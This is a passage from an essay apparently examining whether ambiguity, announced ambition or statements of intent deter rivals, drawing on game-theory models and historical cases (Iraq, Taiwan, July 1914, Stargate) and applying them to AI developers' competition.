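### Iraq and Israel

The paper's two main examples are Iraq and Israel. Iraq was suspected of having weapons of mass destruction. When Saddam told his inner circle that it had none, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt about it, because he thought his enemies would then feel free to attack. Israel is believed to have nuclear weapons but refuses to discuss them, possibly because this can deter attackers without an open declaration, which might bring sanctions or start a regional arms race.

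After the invasion of Iraq, American inspectors led by Charles Duelfer came to a similar view. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, they found that Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous about whether he had weapons of mass destruction, mainly to deter Iran rather than the United States. Many of his own senior officers did not know until late 2002 whether Iraq had them.

Iraq is still an awkward example for the theory, because the United States invaded. The political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue that the main American motive was to stop a suspected nuclear programme. If they are right, doubt helped to provoke the attack. It is also unclear how far Iraq chose to be ambiguous. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a government with no good option, because sanctions were unlikely to be lifted if it admitted more and would stay in place if it kept denying. The leadership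 also had trouble controlling the subordinates who carried out its policy, and an outsider could easily have mistaken the resulting confusion for a strategy.

### Two audiences with opposite fears

Iraq faced two enemies who drew opposite conclusions from the same doubt about its military strength. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) models this situation, with one adversary inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other inclined to attack preemptively if it is becoming strong. Ambiguity can be an equilibrium, depending on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

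Baliga and Sjöström show in *The Hobbesian Trap* how doubt about whether a small power is armed could deter two types of big power. In this simpler version of their model, the big power can see how much the small power spends on weapons but not whether the programme succeeds. A greedy big power wants the small power's resources and attacks if the small power is probably unarmed. A fearful one worries about terrorists and attacks if the small power is probably armed. Suppose the greedy type attacks when the chance of weapons is below 30 per cent, and the fearful type when it is above 60. The small power can then run a programme with a 30 per cent chance of success, keep the result secret, and never be attacked. If the result became public, the fearful type would attack after a success and the greedy type after a failure.

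Ambiguity fails if any chance of weapons high enough to deter a greedy rival would also alarm a fearful one. This may have happened to Iraq, although nobody can directly observe the thresholds for deterrence and alarm.

The small power must also be unsure which type it faces. If it knew the big power was fearful, it would invite inspectors whenever it had no weapons, so refusing them would reveal that it was armed. If it knew the big power was greedy, it would show its weapons whenever it had them. Ambiguity therefore depends on the small power not knowing whether its rivals respond to strength by escalating or backing down, or on it having rivals of both kinds. An AI developer with several competitors could well be in this position.

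### How often doubt deters

Almost every country has given up ambiguity about nuclear weapons, which is odd if ambiguity is so useful. In *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, Benson and Wen (2012) point out that 190 countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were outside it. They compare two versions of a game in which a strong state can attack a weaker state that might build nuclear weapons, pay it to disarm, or do nothing. The weaker state is either "motivated", meaning that it wants the weapons for their own sake, or normal. The strong state can see whether the weaker state has armed in only one of the versions.

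Benson and Wen find that deterrence by doubt exists but is rare. A case counts as an example only if some type of country stays unarmed and safe under ambiguity but might arm and be attacked under inspections, and ambiguity leaves nobody worse off. They divide the possible cases into six regions, according to how much the strong state fears the weapons and how much a motivated country wants them. Only one region contains examples. There, visible arming suggests that a country is motivated, which makes the strong state more willing to attack. This danger leads some normal countries to arm for protection, and hiding everyone's decisions removes the danger. In the other five regions, inspections lead to no more war than ambiguity, and in several they lead to less.

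The comparison cannot show how rare deterrence by doubt is in practice, because the six regions on the diagram are not equally likely situations. But Benson and Wen argue that the conditions for it are demanding. Weapons must be valuable enough in a war to outweigh both the cost of building them and the cost of the war, and motivated countries must value owning them even more than using them. They think India before its 1998 nuclear tests may qualify. India worried about two nuclear-capable neighbours and wanted the status of a nuclear power, while its programme alarmed the United States much less than North Korea's did. They call Iraq an impure case because it belonged to the NPT and the United States was demanding inspections, whereas in true deterrence by doubt both sides would prefer ambiguity.

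Ambiguity might also help a weaker country extract payments. In *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen 2010), the strong state never pays if it can predict what the weaker country will do, but may pay when it is unsure. Most of this advantage disappears in the 2012 comparison, because wherever ambiguity produces a payment some of the time, inspections produce one every time. Inspections let the strong state check that it isn't wasting its money.

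### Taiwan and the uses of pessimism

In all these models the main secret is what a country has, whereas the American policy on Taiwan leaves unclear what a country would do. China and Taiwan both have a fair idea of American military strength, but neither can be certain that the United States would use it to defend the island. RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes the aim as "dual deterrence". The chance that the United States would intervene is meant to deter China from attacking, and the chance that it wouldn't is meant to deter Taiwan from provoking China.

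In the model in *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, ambiguity about whether the United States would defend Taiwan deters China better than a clear policy. A promise of protection leads Taiwan to spend less on its own defence, and neutrality invites China to attack. The ambiguity is of the kind Daniel Ellsberg described, in which the probability of American help is unknown. China then behaves as if help would come, and Taiwan behaves as if it would not. If both sides instead thought the chance of help was 50 per cent, China would be only half deterred and Taiwan half reassured.

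In *The strategic use of ambiguity*, Riedel and Sass propose games in which players can base their choices on Ellsberg urns, which hold coloured balls in unknown proportions. Their opponents then cannot assign a single probability to what they will do. Opponents who dislike such uncertainty plan for the worst. If the chance that the United States would help Taiwan could be anything from 20 to 80 per cent, China would plan for 80 and Taiwan for 20.

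In the model, the policy is also available only to a great power sufficiently stronger than its competitor. As China approaches American strength and can offer its own guarantees, the United States does better to commit itself, giving up some deterrence to keep Taiwan from changing sides. A Brookings paper (2026) makes a similar recommendation for simpler reasons, arguing that China now has the ability and the incentive to use force, so being unclear about American resolve encourages miscalculation.

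Benson's *Constructing International Security* recounts that in July 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, refused to promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral and also refused to give France and Russia firm guarantees. Many people have blamed the war partly on this ambiguity. Grey's critics have to assume that Germany would have believed a clear commitment and backed down, which is hard to establish.

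The Taiwan model works because its two audiences fear opposite things, whereas AI developers' rivals mostly fear the same thing. In any of the three earlier games, a pessimistic player will plan for a rival that races. This makes the player hold back in chicken but race in a stag hunt. Vague statements would therefore restrain opportunistic competitors and provoke frightened ones, just as a plain statement of ambition would. If there are only two players, the rival may also be able to neutralize the ambiguity. *Ellsberg games and the strategic use of ambiguity* finds that a player can sometimes make itself immune to an opponent's ambiguity by choosing the strategy with the best worst case, although in a negotiation among three players ambiguity can produce a peace that is otherwise impossible.

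### From hidden weapons to hidden aims

Baliga and Sjöström's main result is about hidden capability. Hidden aims also matter in their model, since uncertainty about who is crazy lets armed countries stay silent. But the small power does not deter anyone by concealing what it wants, so their case for secrecy about weapons does not automatically extend to secrecy about plans. However, they say in *The Hobbesian Trap* that uncertainty can promote peace by keeping greed in check when actions are strategic substitutes, as in the game of chicken.

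The earlier chicken payoffs show how ambiguity could hold rivals back and how it could go wrong. Under those payoffs, an opportunistic rival holds back if it thinks a developer is more than 60 per cent likely to race. Suppose that 70 per cent of developers are determined to race and 30 per cent are not. If their aims are public, the rival races against the 30 per cent. If their aims are hidden, the rival thinks each developer is 70 per cent likely to race and holds back against all of them, including those that would not have raced.

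Now suppose that only half of the developers are determined. If developers make their aims public, the rival races only against those who are not determined. If they hide their aims, it races every time, and half of those races are against an opponent that will not give way. Whether secrecy about aims holds this rival back depends on the reputation of the whole group, which no single developer controls.

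Research on hidden resolve finds both effects. In a model by the economist Kanniainen, a country less willing to defend itself can exploit an aggressor's uncertainty and make do with a smaller army, while a more committed country may spend more than it needs to. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) examines public threats that would embarrass a leader who backed down. If the embarrassment would be too small to stop bluffing, the challenger cannot tell which defenders would fight. It sometimes challenges one that does, so war is more common than when costly signals distinguish these defenders from bluffers. Trager also finds that a determined state may conceal its intentions even when announcing them would have prevented a war.

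### Rivals that can only outspend each other

The nearest equivalent to an attack in ordinary competition between AI companies is probably a surge of spending meant to take a weaker rival's customers and researchers before it can respond. The small power's weapons would then correspond to a strong AI system that the weaker company holds in reserve. An opportunistic competitor that suspects such a system exists may decide that the surge isn't worth the money.

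In the model, though, an attack is all or nothing and ends the threat from the small power, whereas a company's spending can vary in amount and usually leaves its rival in business. Suppose that a competitor would spend 40 against a weak developer and 20 against a strong one, and thinks the two equally likely. If its best response changes steadily with its beliefs, it will spend 30 while in doubt, the same as its average spending if it knew the truth. Doubt then lowers spending against weak developers and raises it against strong ones, without reducing the average. A larger effect requires an all-or-nothing decision, such as whether to build a very large data centre or enter a new market.

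The small power's reason for arming transfers better. Under disclosure, it arms because visible weapons make opportunists back off. If a developer's visible investment makes rivals cut back, the developer has the same reason to invest more than it otherwise would, and secrecy removes that reason. If visible investment instead makes rivals spend more, openness gives the developer a reason for restraint, which secrecy also removes. Secrecy could therefore slow a race among opportunists and speed up one among frightened companies, apart from any effects of hidden progress on a technology race.

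An opportunistic big power can also easily leave the small power alone instead of attacking, and bear whatever risk its weapons pose. But a developer that leaves a strong competitor alone may lose its market. If it minds falling behind much more than it minds wasting money, it will respond to doubt by spending on capabilities as insurance against a hostile rival. In the example above, it would then spend more under secrecy than it would on average if it knew the truth.

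## The view that announcing ambition is a way to deter competitors

A company can try to deter rivals by showing them that it intends to be large, instead of keeping them guessing. It hopes they will then see little profit in competing. Economists have studied this strategy mostly in the case of established firms trying to keep newcomers out. In their models, it usually works only if the firm has already taken a step it cannot reverse.

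### Why a factory deters when a threat does not

Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that existing firms keep newcomers out by having enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, even if some of it sits idle when nobody enters. Capacity deters entry partly because the firm cannot undo the investment.

Dixit looked more closely at what the established firm would do with its capacity after a newcomer arrived. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, Dixit (1979) pointed out that the established firm's earlier decisions can change what a newcomer expects to happen if it enters, and that the firm will try to exploit this. AUEB's lecture notes, *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, explain the model he published in 1980. In the model, an established firm builds capacity, a newcomer decides whether to enter, and then the firms choose how much to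 produce. The established firm can add capacity later but cannot get rid of any.

Suppose the market price is 120 minus the total number of units sold. Each unit costs 30 for capacity and 30 to produce, and the newcomer also pays 150 to enter. If the established firm did not fear entry, it would build 30 units of capacity and earn 900. But a newcomer could then sell 15 units at 75 each and make a profit of 75 after paying to enter.

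The established firm might threaten to raise its output to 36 if anyone enters. A newcomer that believed this would stay away, because it would lose 6. But the threat is not credible, because after entry each of the six extra units would cost 60 and add only about 39 to the firm's revenue, since it would lower the price of everything else the firm sells.

Now suppose the firm builds all 36 units in advance. The cost of the extra capacity is sunk, meaning the firm can't get it back, so only the production cost of 30 matters. Even the last unit adds about 36 to revenue, so the firm will use its full capacity and the newcomer will stay out. The firm earns 864, slightly less than 900 but much more than the 450 it would earn if it built 30 and had to share the market.

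| Capacity built in advance | Firm's output after entry | Newcomer's output | Price | Newcomer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 250 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 | 75 | 75 |
| 36 | 36 | 12 | 72 | −6 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 70 | −50 |

The last row shows the limit of the strategy. Beyond 40 units, extra output would bring in less than it costs to produce, so a firm with 50 units of capacity would use only 40 and would deter rivals no more than a firm with 40. Firms in Dixit's model therefore never build capacity that they leave idle. According to AUEB, idle capacity can occur if the firms' outputs are strategic complements, a case studied by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer.

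Deterrence also depends on the cost of entry. With these numbers, a newcomer that has to pay more than 225 stays out even if the established firm builds no extra capacity, and one that pays less than 100 enters whatever the firm builds. The firm therefore gains from extra capacity only when entry costs between 100 and 225. If it is unsure about demand or costs, it needs a larger margin of safety, which makes deterrence less attractive. Real firms may not try it often. Across 38 chemical products, established producers rarely built excess capacity to keep newcomers out.

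The same logic applies beyond factories. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare defines investment very broadly, requiring only that the cost is sunk and that others can believe the firm won't undo it. A contract can also deter entry. In a model by Aghion and Bolton that AUEB describes, a buyer values a product at 1, an established firm can make it for 0.5, and a newcomer's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without a contract, the newcomer enters whenever its cost is below 0.5. If the buyer has agreed to pay the established firm 0.75, with a penalty of 0.5 for leaving, the newcomer has to charge 0.25 or less to win the sale, so it enters half as often. Some newcomers that could make the product more cheaply than the established firm therefore stay out.

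### When it pays to look tough

The analysis is different if the rival will stay in the market whatever happens. In 1984 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole sorted such cases by whether an investment makes a firm a tougher or softer competitor, and by whether its rival responds to toughness by backing off or fighting back.

| | Rival backs off from a tough competitor | Rival fights back against a tough competitor |
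|---|---|---|
| **Investment makes the firm tougher** | Top dog: invest heavily | Puppy dog: invest little |
| **Investment makes the firm softer** | Lean and hungry look: invest little | Fat cat: invest heavily |

*The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy* illustrates the "top dog" with a company that enters a market on a large scale to keep Sony out. A "puppy dog" avoids building a large factory because its rival would cut prices in response. A "fat cat" might spend heavily on winning loyal customers. It then has less reason to cut prices, since it would lose money on customers who were already willing to pay more, and its rival can compete less aggressively too.

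The main objection to announcing ambition is that if rivals fight back, a firm that makes itself look tougher ends up with tougher competition. This applies only to rivals that will still be in the market afterwards. A firm that can keep a newcomer out altogether should look tough however rivals tend to respond, because a company that never enters cannot fight back.

Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* adds to Dixit's model fixed costs that a firm can avoid by leaving the market. A newcomer can then also use capacity to drive out the established firm, by building so much that the established firm does better to leave. To prevent this, the established firm usually has to build less at the start, and the higher the avoidable costs, the less it can build. Visible ambition can therefore weaken a firm if it brings large costs that the firm could avoid by leaving.

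### How the race to be first uses up the prize

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied what happens when two firms are waiting for the right moment to launch a new technology and each would like to launch just before the other.

In the invented example below, the technology gets cheaper and better over time, and the best time for a single launch is month 24. The firm that launches second does so much later and earns 30.

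| Month of first launch | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80 | 30 |
| 20 | 75 | 30 |
| 16 | 62 | 30 |
| 12 | 45 | 30 |
| 9 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 12 | 30 |

Suppose firm A plans to launch in month 24. Firm B would earn only 30 by following, so it prefers to launch in month 23 and earn nearly 80. A expects this and moves to month 22. Each step makes the launch slightly less profitable but still leaves the leader better off than the follower. The process stops at month 9, when leading is worth no more than following. Together the firms earn 60, but they would have earned 110 if one had been able to wait safely until month 24.

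Here both firms know everything, and they rush because each can see exactly what the other will do, whereas in the spirals of fear described earlier, doubt about a rival's aims could start a race that nobody wanted. Announcing a launch in month 24 would not help firm A, since B would only learn which date to beat.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that firms can sometimes wait. Suppose both firms could launch together in month 30 and earn 60 each. In the example, they would not wait, because either could earn 80 by launching alone in month 24. If launching alone never earned more than 55, neither would gain by launching early, and both could wait. Fudenberg and Tirole's result that leader and follower earn the same holds for two firms but does not generally hold for larger groups.

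A visible lead can deter rivals more than an announced date can. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can sometimes make rivals give up. This depends on whether a rival can leapfrog the leader, which would give it a reason to stay in the race.

### When firms can't see each other's costs or progress

Secrecy can slow this kind of rush. *Real Options and Preemption Under Incomplete Information* (Lambrecht and Perraudin, 1999) models firms that can pay a fixed cost to receive an income that varies randomly over time. The first firm to invest takes the whole market, and each firm knows its own cost but not its rival's.

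With a 2.5 per cent interest rate and 10 per cent volatility, a firm without rivals would wait until the expected income was worth 1.56 times the cost. Waiting has value because the income might fall. Two firms that knew they had the same cost would undercut each other until both tried to invest at 1, the point where they merely break even. With private costs, the firm invests at

(*β* + *h*)/(*β* + *h* − 1)

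times its break-even point. Here *β* is about 2.79 and depends on the interest rate and how the income behaves. The threat from the rival is *h*, which is roughly the percentage chance that it will invest when income rises 1 per cent to a new high. If rivals' costs vary widely, *h* might be 1.5 and the firm waits until 1.30. If their costs are bunched closely together, *h* might be 24 and the firm invests at 1.04.

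Private costs therefore delay investment when firms are equally matched, but can hasten it when they are not. Suppose one firm's cost is 100 and its rival's is 120. If both know this, the lower-cost firm can safely wait until just before its rival would break even, which is at 1.2 times the lower-cost firm's own break-even point. If costs are private and *h* is 24, it invests at 1.04 times that point. So a developer that revealed how far behind it was might let the leader wait longer, whereas two developers that revealed they were level would both hurry.

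*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) assumes that each firm's progress is secret, rather than its cost. Each firm's invention improves at random moments that its rival cannot observe, and the firm decides when to stop and file for a patent. Early on, a firm holds out for a valuable invention because its rival probably has little to patent. As time passes, the rival has probably made more progress, so the firm becomes willing to patent something less valuable. Secrecy makes the race last longer, because if progress were public, both firms would be willing to stop at low values from the start.

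A rival's inactivity has opposite implications in the two models. In Lambrecht and Perraudin's model it is reassuring, because a rival that still hasn't invested after the opportunity has improved probably has a higher cost than the firm thought. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model it becomes more alarming over time, because a rival that hasn't filed for a patent may have been improving its invention all along. The implications differ because costs are fixed in the first model, while progress accumulates in the second.

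Hopenhayn and Squintani's result is about when firms disclose an invention, not how hard they work on it, because they assume each firm does a fixed amount of research. An AI developer in the same position might hold a model back for longer while spending as much as ever on building it.

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) considers researchers who have breakthroughs in secret and must choose how long to develop them before publishing. If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate, a researcher always waits the same length of time. Suppose, for simplicity, that an idea gains value in proportion to the time spent on it and becomes worthless if a rival publishes first. It is then best to wait about 10 months if a rival has a 10 per cent chance of a breakthrough each month, and about 5 months if the chance is 20 per cent. If breakthroughs become more frequent over time,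 the waits get shorter. Bobtcheff and colleagues also found that being closer to a technology's frontier makes it more valuable to let an idea mature.

Whether secrecy hastens or delays action depends partly on the comparison. A firm with a hidden rival moves sooner than one without rivals, but often later than one that can see an equally strong rival. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, found that private information also tends to reduce the losses from rushing when a firm does not know whether it has a competitor at all.

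If each firm thinks there is a slight chance that the other is an imitator that would never go first, the rush can disappear even when being first is very valuable. In the arms race model discussed earlier, a small doubt had the opposite effect because it was about whether the other side might be aggressive.

A pause in spending can also be hard to interpret. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) presents a model in which the results of an investment arrive after a delay, and the players alternate between periods of falling investment and complete breaks. A rival that stops spending may therefore be waiting for results rather than showing restraint.

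### Products that may not exist

Announcing a product costs much less than building a factory. Computer companies have often faced accusations of promoting "vaporware", which means falsely announcing a new product in advance, perhaps to deter competitors.

Haan (2003), in *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, showed that announcements can deter even rational competitors. In his model, only the established firm knows whether it can bring out a new product. Suppose a newcomer would gain 30 against a firm with nothing ready and lose 60 against a firm with a new product. It will stay out if it thinks an announcement has more than a one in three chance of being true, so announcements can deter it even if most of them are false. Haan also found that the possibility of vaporware can hurt consumers even when the firm has a new product.

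But an announcement can reveal that a market is worth entering. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models this problem with an established firm and a potential rival that each have a private estimate of the market for a new product. If the established firm says that it is developing the product, the rival may expect tougher competition, but may also conclude that the market is larger than it thought. The established firm might do better to launch without warning.

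In *Truth or Consequences*, Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) found evidence in software announcements consistent with some companies deliberately using vaporware to discourage competitors. This evidence is hard to interpret because software is often late for ordinary reasons, and an outsider can't easily tell a bluff from an optimistic schedule. A company that expects to make more announcements also has a reason to be honest, since customers and competitors will remember the false ones.

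### When ambition provokes a matching response

In these models, ambition discourages rivals most reliably when the investment has already happened, it is large enough to make competing unprofitable, and rivals have not yet paid for their own capacity. All three conditions hold for the 36 units in the factory example.

A plan for next year, by contrast, leaves rivals time to act before the firm does, so in a preemption game it may make them hurry. They may also invest more if they learn from it that the market is promising, or if they are already committed and respond to toughness by fighting back. Researchers can use data, such as records of announced plans in the car, airline and paper industries, to measure how often firms match each other in practice.

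The factory example resembles the earlier game of chicken, because each unit the established firm sells makes the market less attractive to the newcomer. But if AI developers expect the company with the best model to take most of the customers, a rival's large investment could make them fear being left behind and see their own investment as more necessary, as in the stag hunt.

### Data centres as commitments

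On 21 January 2025 OpenAI announced the Stargate Project, a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI. It said it would begin spending $100 billion immediately. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competed with OpenAI, replied on X that the backers did not "actually have the money". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Musk was wrong and invited him to visit the first site, where work was already under way.

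The argument between Musk and Altman fits Dixit's model well. Musk treated the $500 billion as a threat that the companies could not carry out, and Altman responded by pointing to construction they had already begun. Most of the spending was still only planned, and OpenAI and its partners could reduce or delay it.

Three days after the Stargate announcement, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta planned $60 billion to $65 billion in capital spending for 2025 and would end the year with more than 1.3 million graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models. Stargate evidently had not deterred Meta. But it is also hard to say that Stargate provoked the spending, because Meta had already told investors in October 2024 to expect significant growth in capital spending in 2025.

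There are good reasons to doubt that such announcements would deter a company like Meta. It already had data centres, a large business to pay for more of them, and a reason to expect demand for AI to grow. A rival's new data centre does not fill a growing market the way the 36 units filled the market in the example. Investment in data centres is also easier to reverse than it looks, because owners usually build in stages and can rent out computing power they don't need, possibly to the competitors they hoped to deter.

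The same announcement could deter smaller companies from entering the market while doing little to restrain the largest developers. Once a developer has paid for its chips, it can keep serving customers at any price that covers electricity and other running costs. A start-up that still has to raise billions of dollars for chips would have to compete with those prices, and investors might decide not to fund it.

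If chips and grid connections are scarce, a developer that has signed binding orders for them leaves less for others, which may keep some competitors small. But announcing plans before signing gives rivals a reason to order first.

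## The view that statements of intent change little

The three views so far all assume that a rival's choices depend heavily on what it believes about a developer's aims. Sceptics reply that the rival has little reason to believe the developer's statements, and that it may not act differently even if it believes them.

### What anyone would say

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war is costly and both would do better to agree on a settlement that reflected their chances of winning. One reason is that they may misjudge each other's strength or resolve. Fearon argues that they can't solve this just by asking, because each state also wants a good settlement and so has a reason to exaggerate its strength or resolve.

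In his model, one state seizes as much of a disputed territory as it dares, and the other gives in or fights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first state can seize 20 or 40. No opponent would fight over 20, but there is a 30 per cent chance that this one is resolute and would fight over 40. If it fights, the first state loses 10. Seizing 40 is then worth 25 on average, more than the certain 20, so the first state does it and accepts a 30 per cent risk of war.

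Suppose the opponent can announce beforehand whether it would fight over 40. Both a resolute opponent and a bluffer would say yes, because both would rather lose 20 than 40. The first state therefore learns nothing, and the risk of war stays at 30 per cent. Fearon proved that announcements never have any effect in this model if making them doesn't change either side's payoffs and the first state doesn't pick its demand at random.

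He found the same problem in July 1914. On 21 July Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that the Russians would not accept military action against Serbia. Jagow, the German secretary of state, had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning made little impression. The German chancellor was hiding how firmly Germany backed Austria, so he avoided asking Britain pointed questions. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

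Sometimes telling a rival the truth would give away an advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they would not have believed a boast about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

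Fearon accepted that an announcement can be informative if the speaker gives up or risks something by making it. But states often prove their resolve by doing something that risks war, such as mobilising troops, and this can bring on the war they hoped to avoid.

### Aims that are hidden and can change

Political scientist Sebastian Rosato's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (International Security, 2015) goes further and argues that great powers can never be confident about each other's intentions. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Other evidence is little better, since scholars with access to the documents still argue about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or dominance. Knowing that it wanted security would not settle much, because a state can seek security by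 eliminating its rivals.

Rosato also points out that an aggressive state may pose as peaceful to lull its victims, while a peaceful state may pose as aggressive to deter attackers. Listeners therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that every state is a bit more aggressive than it claims.

Weapons are hard to interpret too. Rosato cites the 1932 World Disarmament Conference, where states could not separate defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI chips are similarly hard to interpret, because a developer can use the same chips to do safety research or to train a more powerful model.

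Future intentions are even harder to judge. New leaders take over, old ones change their minds, and shifts in power or technology give everyone reason to reconsider. All of this can happen quickly at an AI company. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for stock market listings, although OpenAI had postponed its own until after 2026. Directors who answer to new shareholders may not feel bound by what the company said before it listed.

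John Mearsheimer, probably the best-known sceptic, called future intentions "simply unknowable" in an interview, *Conversations in International Relations* (2006). He thinks intentions matter, and argued that states would have no reason to compete if they wanted only to survive and knew this about each other. So he agrees with the scholars who blame races on uncertainty about aims, and disagrees only in thinking that nobody can do much to reduce that uncertainty. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), he still describes great power competition as endemic.

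This argument shows that a state can never be certain of another's aims, but a rival may not need certainty. The stag-hunt developer described earlier holds back whenever it thinks its rival is less than about 47 per cent likely to race. A statement that lowered its estimate from 55 to 45 per cent would change its choice, even though it would still be very unsure. The sceptics therefore have to show that statements cannot shift beliefs even this far.

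Scholars also dispute whether actions can change beliefs about a rival's intentions. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, debated with Rosato whether great powers can discern intentions. In Kydd's model of the spiral, a state that trusts its rival can reveal peaceful aims by not arming. Rosato objects that great powers rarely disarm much, because doing so would leave them vulnerable and make them look weak.

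### Promises that a shift in power undoes

An honest promise can be worthless if the party making it will later have strong reason to break it. Powell (2006) studied this problem in *War as a Commitment Problem*, using models in which no one has private information.

Suppose two states divide an income worth 100 in total, of which 10 arrives this year. A war would destroy a tenth of the income and give the rest to the winner. The stronger state would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, but from next year the weaker state would have that chance instead. The table shows what each state can expect, in today's values.

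| | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 63 | 27 |
| Permanent split of 65 to 35 | 65 | 35 |
| Peace now, new bargain next year | At most 43 | At least 57 |

Both states prefer the permanent split to war, and the rising state may sincerely offer it. But next year the rising state will be able to get more by fighting than the split gives it, so it will demand a new bargain. Even if the declining state takes all of this year's income, it cannot expect more than 43 from waiting, so it attacks now. In Fearon's version of the argument, such a state fears the peace it will have to accept more than a future attack.

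The shift has to be large and fast. If the rising state's chance of winning were going to reach only 45 per cent, the declining state would do slightly better by keeping the peace.

Where a state might invade a rival, an AI developer might speed up its own work. If a developer expects that a rival's AI will soon accelerate the rival's research and give it a commanding lead, the developer has a reason to race while the two are level. This is true even if the rival sincerely promises not to exploit that lead, because the promise will be far more tempting to break once the lead exists. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's arguments to states and concludes that commitment problems in particular add to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

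Powell also doubts that learning more about a rival always helps. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, British officials were still unsure how far Hitler meant to go. Once he had occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they grew more confident that he wanted more than they were willing to give. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Beliefs about intentions mattered, although Hitler's actions seem to have changed them more than his words did.

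How often commitment problems cause conflict is uncertain. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, points out that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more. By then both sides usually know each other well, so ignorance poorly explains why they are still fighting. But he calls the emphasis on commitment a research "bet" based on limited evidence. He also notes that a side losing power can often offset part of the shift by spending more on arms. A developer falling behind could likewise buy more chips, though that would be a form of racing.

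### When racing pays whatever the rival does

The sceptics' simplest argument comes from the prisoner's dilemma, which Powell calls "a classic commitment problem". The table uses the payoffs of the earlier racing game to show how much better racing is than holding back, depending on what a developer believes about its rival. It also includes the stag hunt for comparison.

| Believed chance that the rival races | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
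|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 40% | −0.07 | 0.38 |
| 0% | −0.45 | 0.30 |

In the earlier stag hunt, a statement of restraint stopped the developer from racing by lowering its estimate of the chance that its rival would race from 65 per cent to 40. The same statement makes racing only slightly less attractive in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer would race even if it were certain of its rival's good intentions.

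Changing the payoffs would work better. A penalty of 0.4 for racing would turn this prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which a developer races only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to race. The same statement would then change the developer's choice. So a sceptic can consistently think that statements are useless today but would matter under a law that penalised racing.

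People in a prisoner's dilemma can often cooperate if they expect to meet again, since each can threaten to retaliate next time. Fearon thought this would fail if one betrayal could end the game. He imagined two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation would not deter them, because the victim would be dead. Developers that expect the first superintelligence to settle the competition for good would be in much the same position.

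Several writers describe AI competition in these terms. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon put the prisoner's dilemma in the title of a 2025 report for RAND. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites their report, warns that otherwise responsible actors could cut corners if they thought the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Officials might even tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Axios wrote that any lab or country slowing down alone risks "commercial, strategic and technological defeat", and that American labs and policymakers feared ceding the frontier to China.

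Other writers expect the same result without using the term. Huamani and Chan note that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, the pursuit of profit and a White House worried about China stand in the way. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also thinks competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

Most of these reasons are about the danger of slowing down alone, which is just as great in a stag hunt. Developers face a prisoner's dilemma only if they would keep racing even when they knew everyone else had stopped. Unlike the fear of being left behind, the prospect of a decisive advantage is some evidence that they would.

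### Why a bare threat can still inform

In 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, in private and as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee neutrality. Germany gave up nothing by sending the reply and committed itself to very little, but from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. Trager built his model to explain cases like this.

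His explanation is that the reply was dangerous for Germany because Russia might believe it and, unable to count on Germany, ally with France. A German government that cared little about Austria would not have taken that risk, so Russia could infer that this government cared a good deal.

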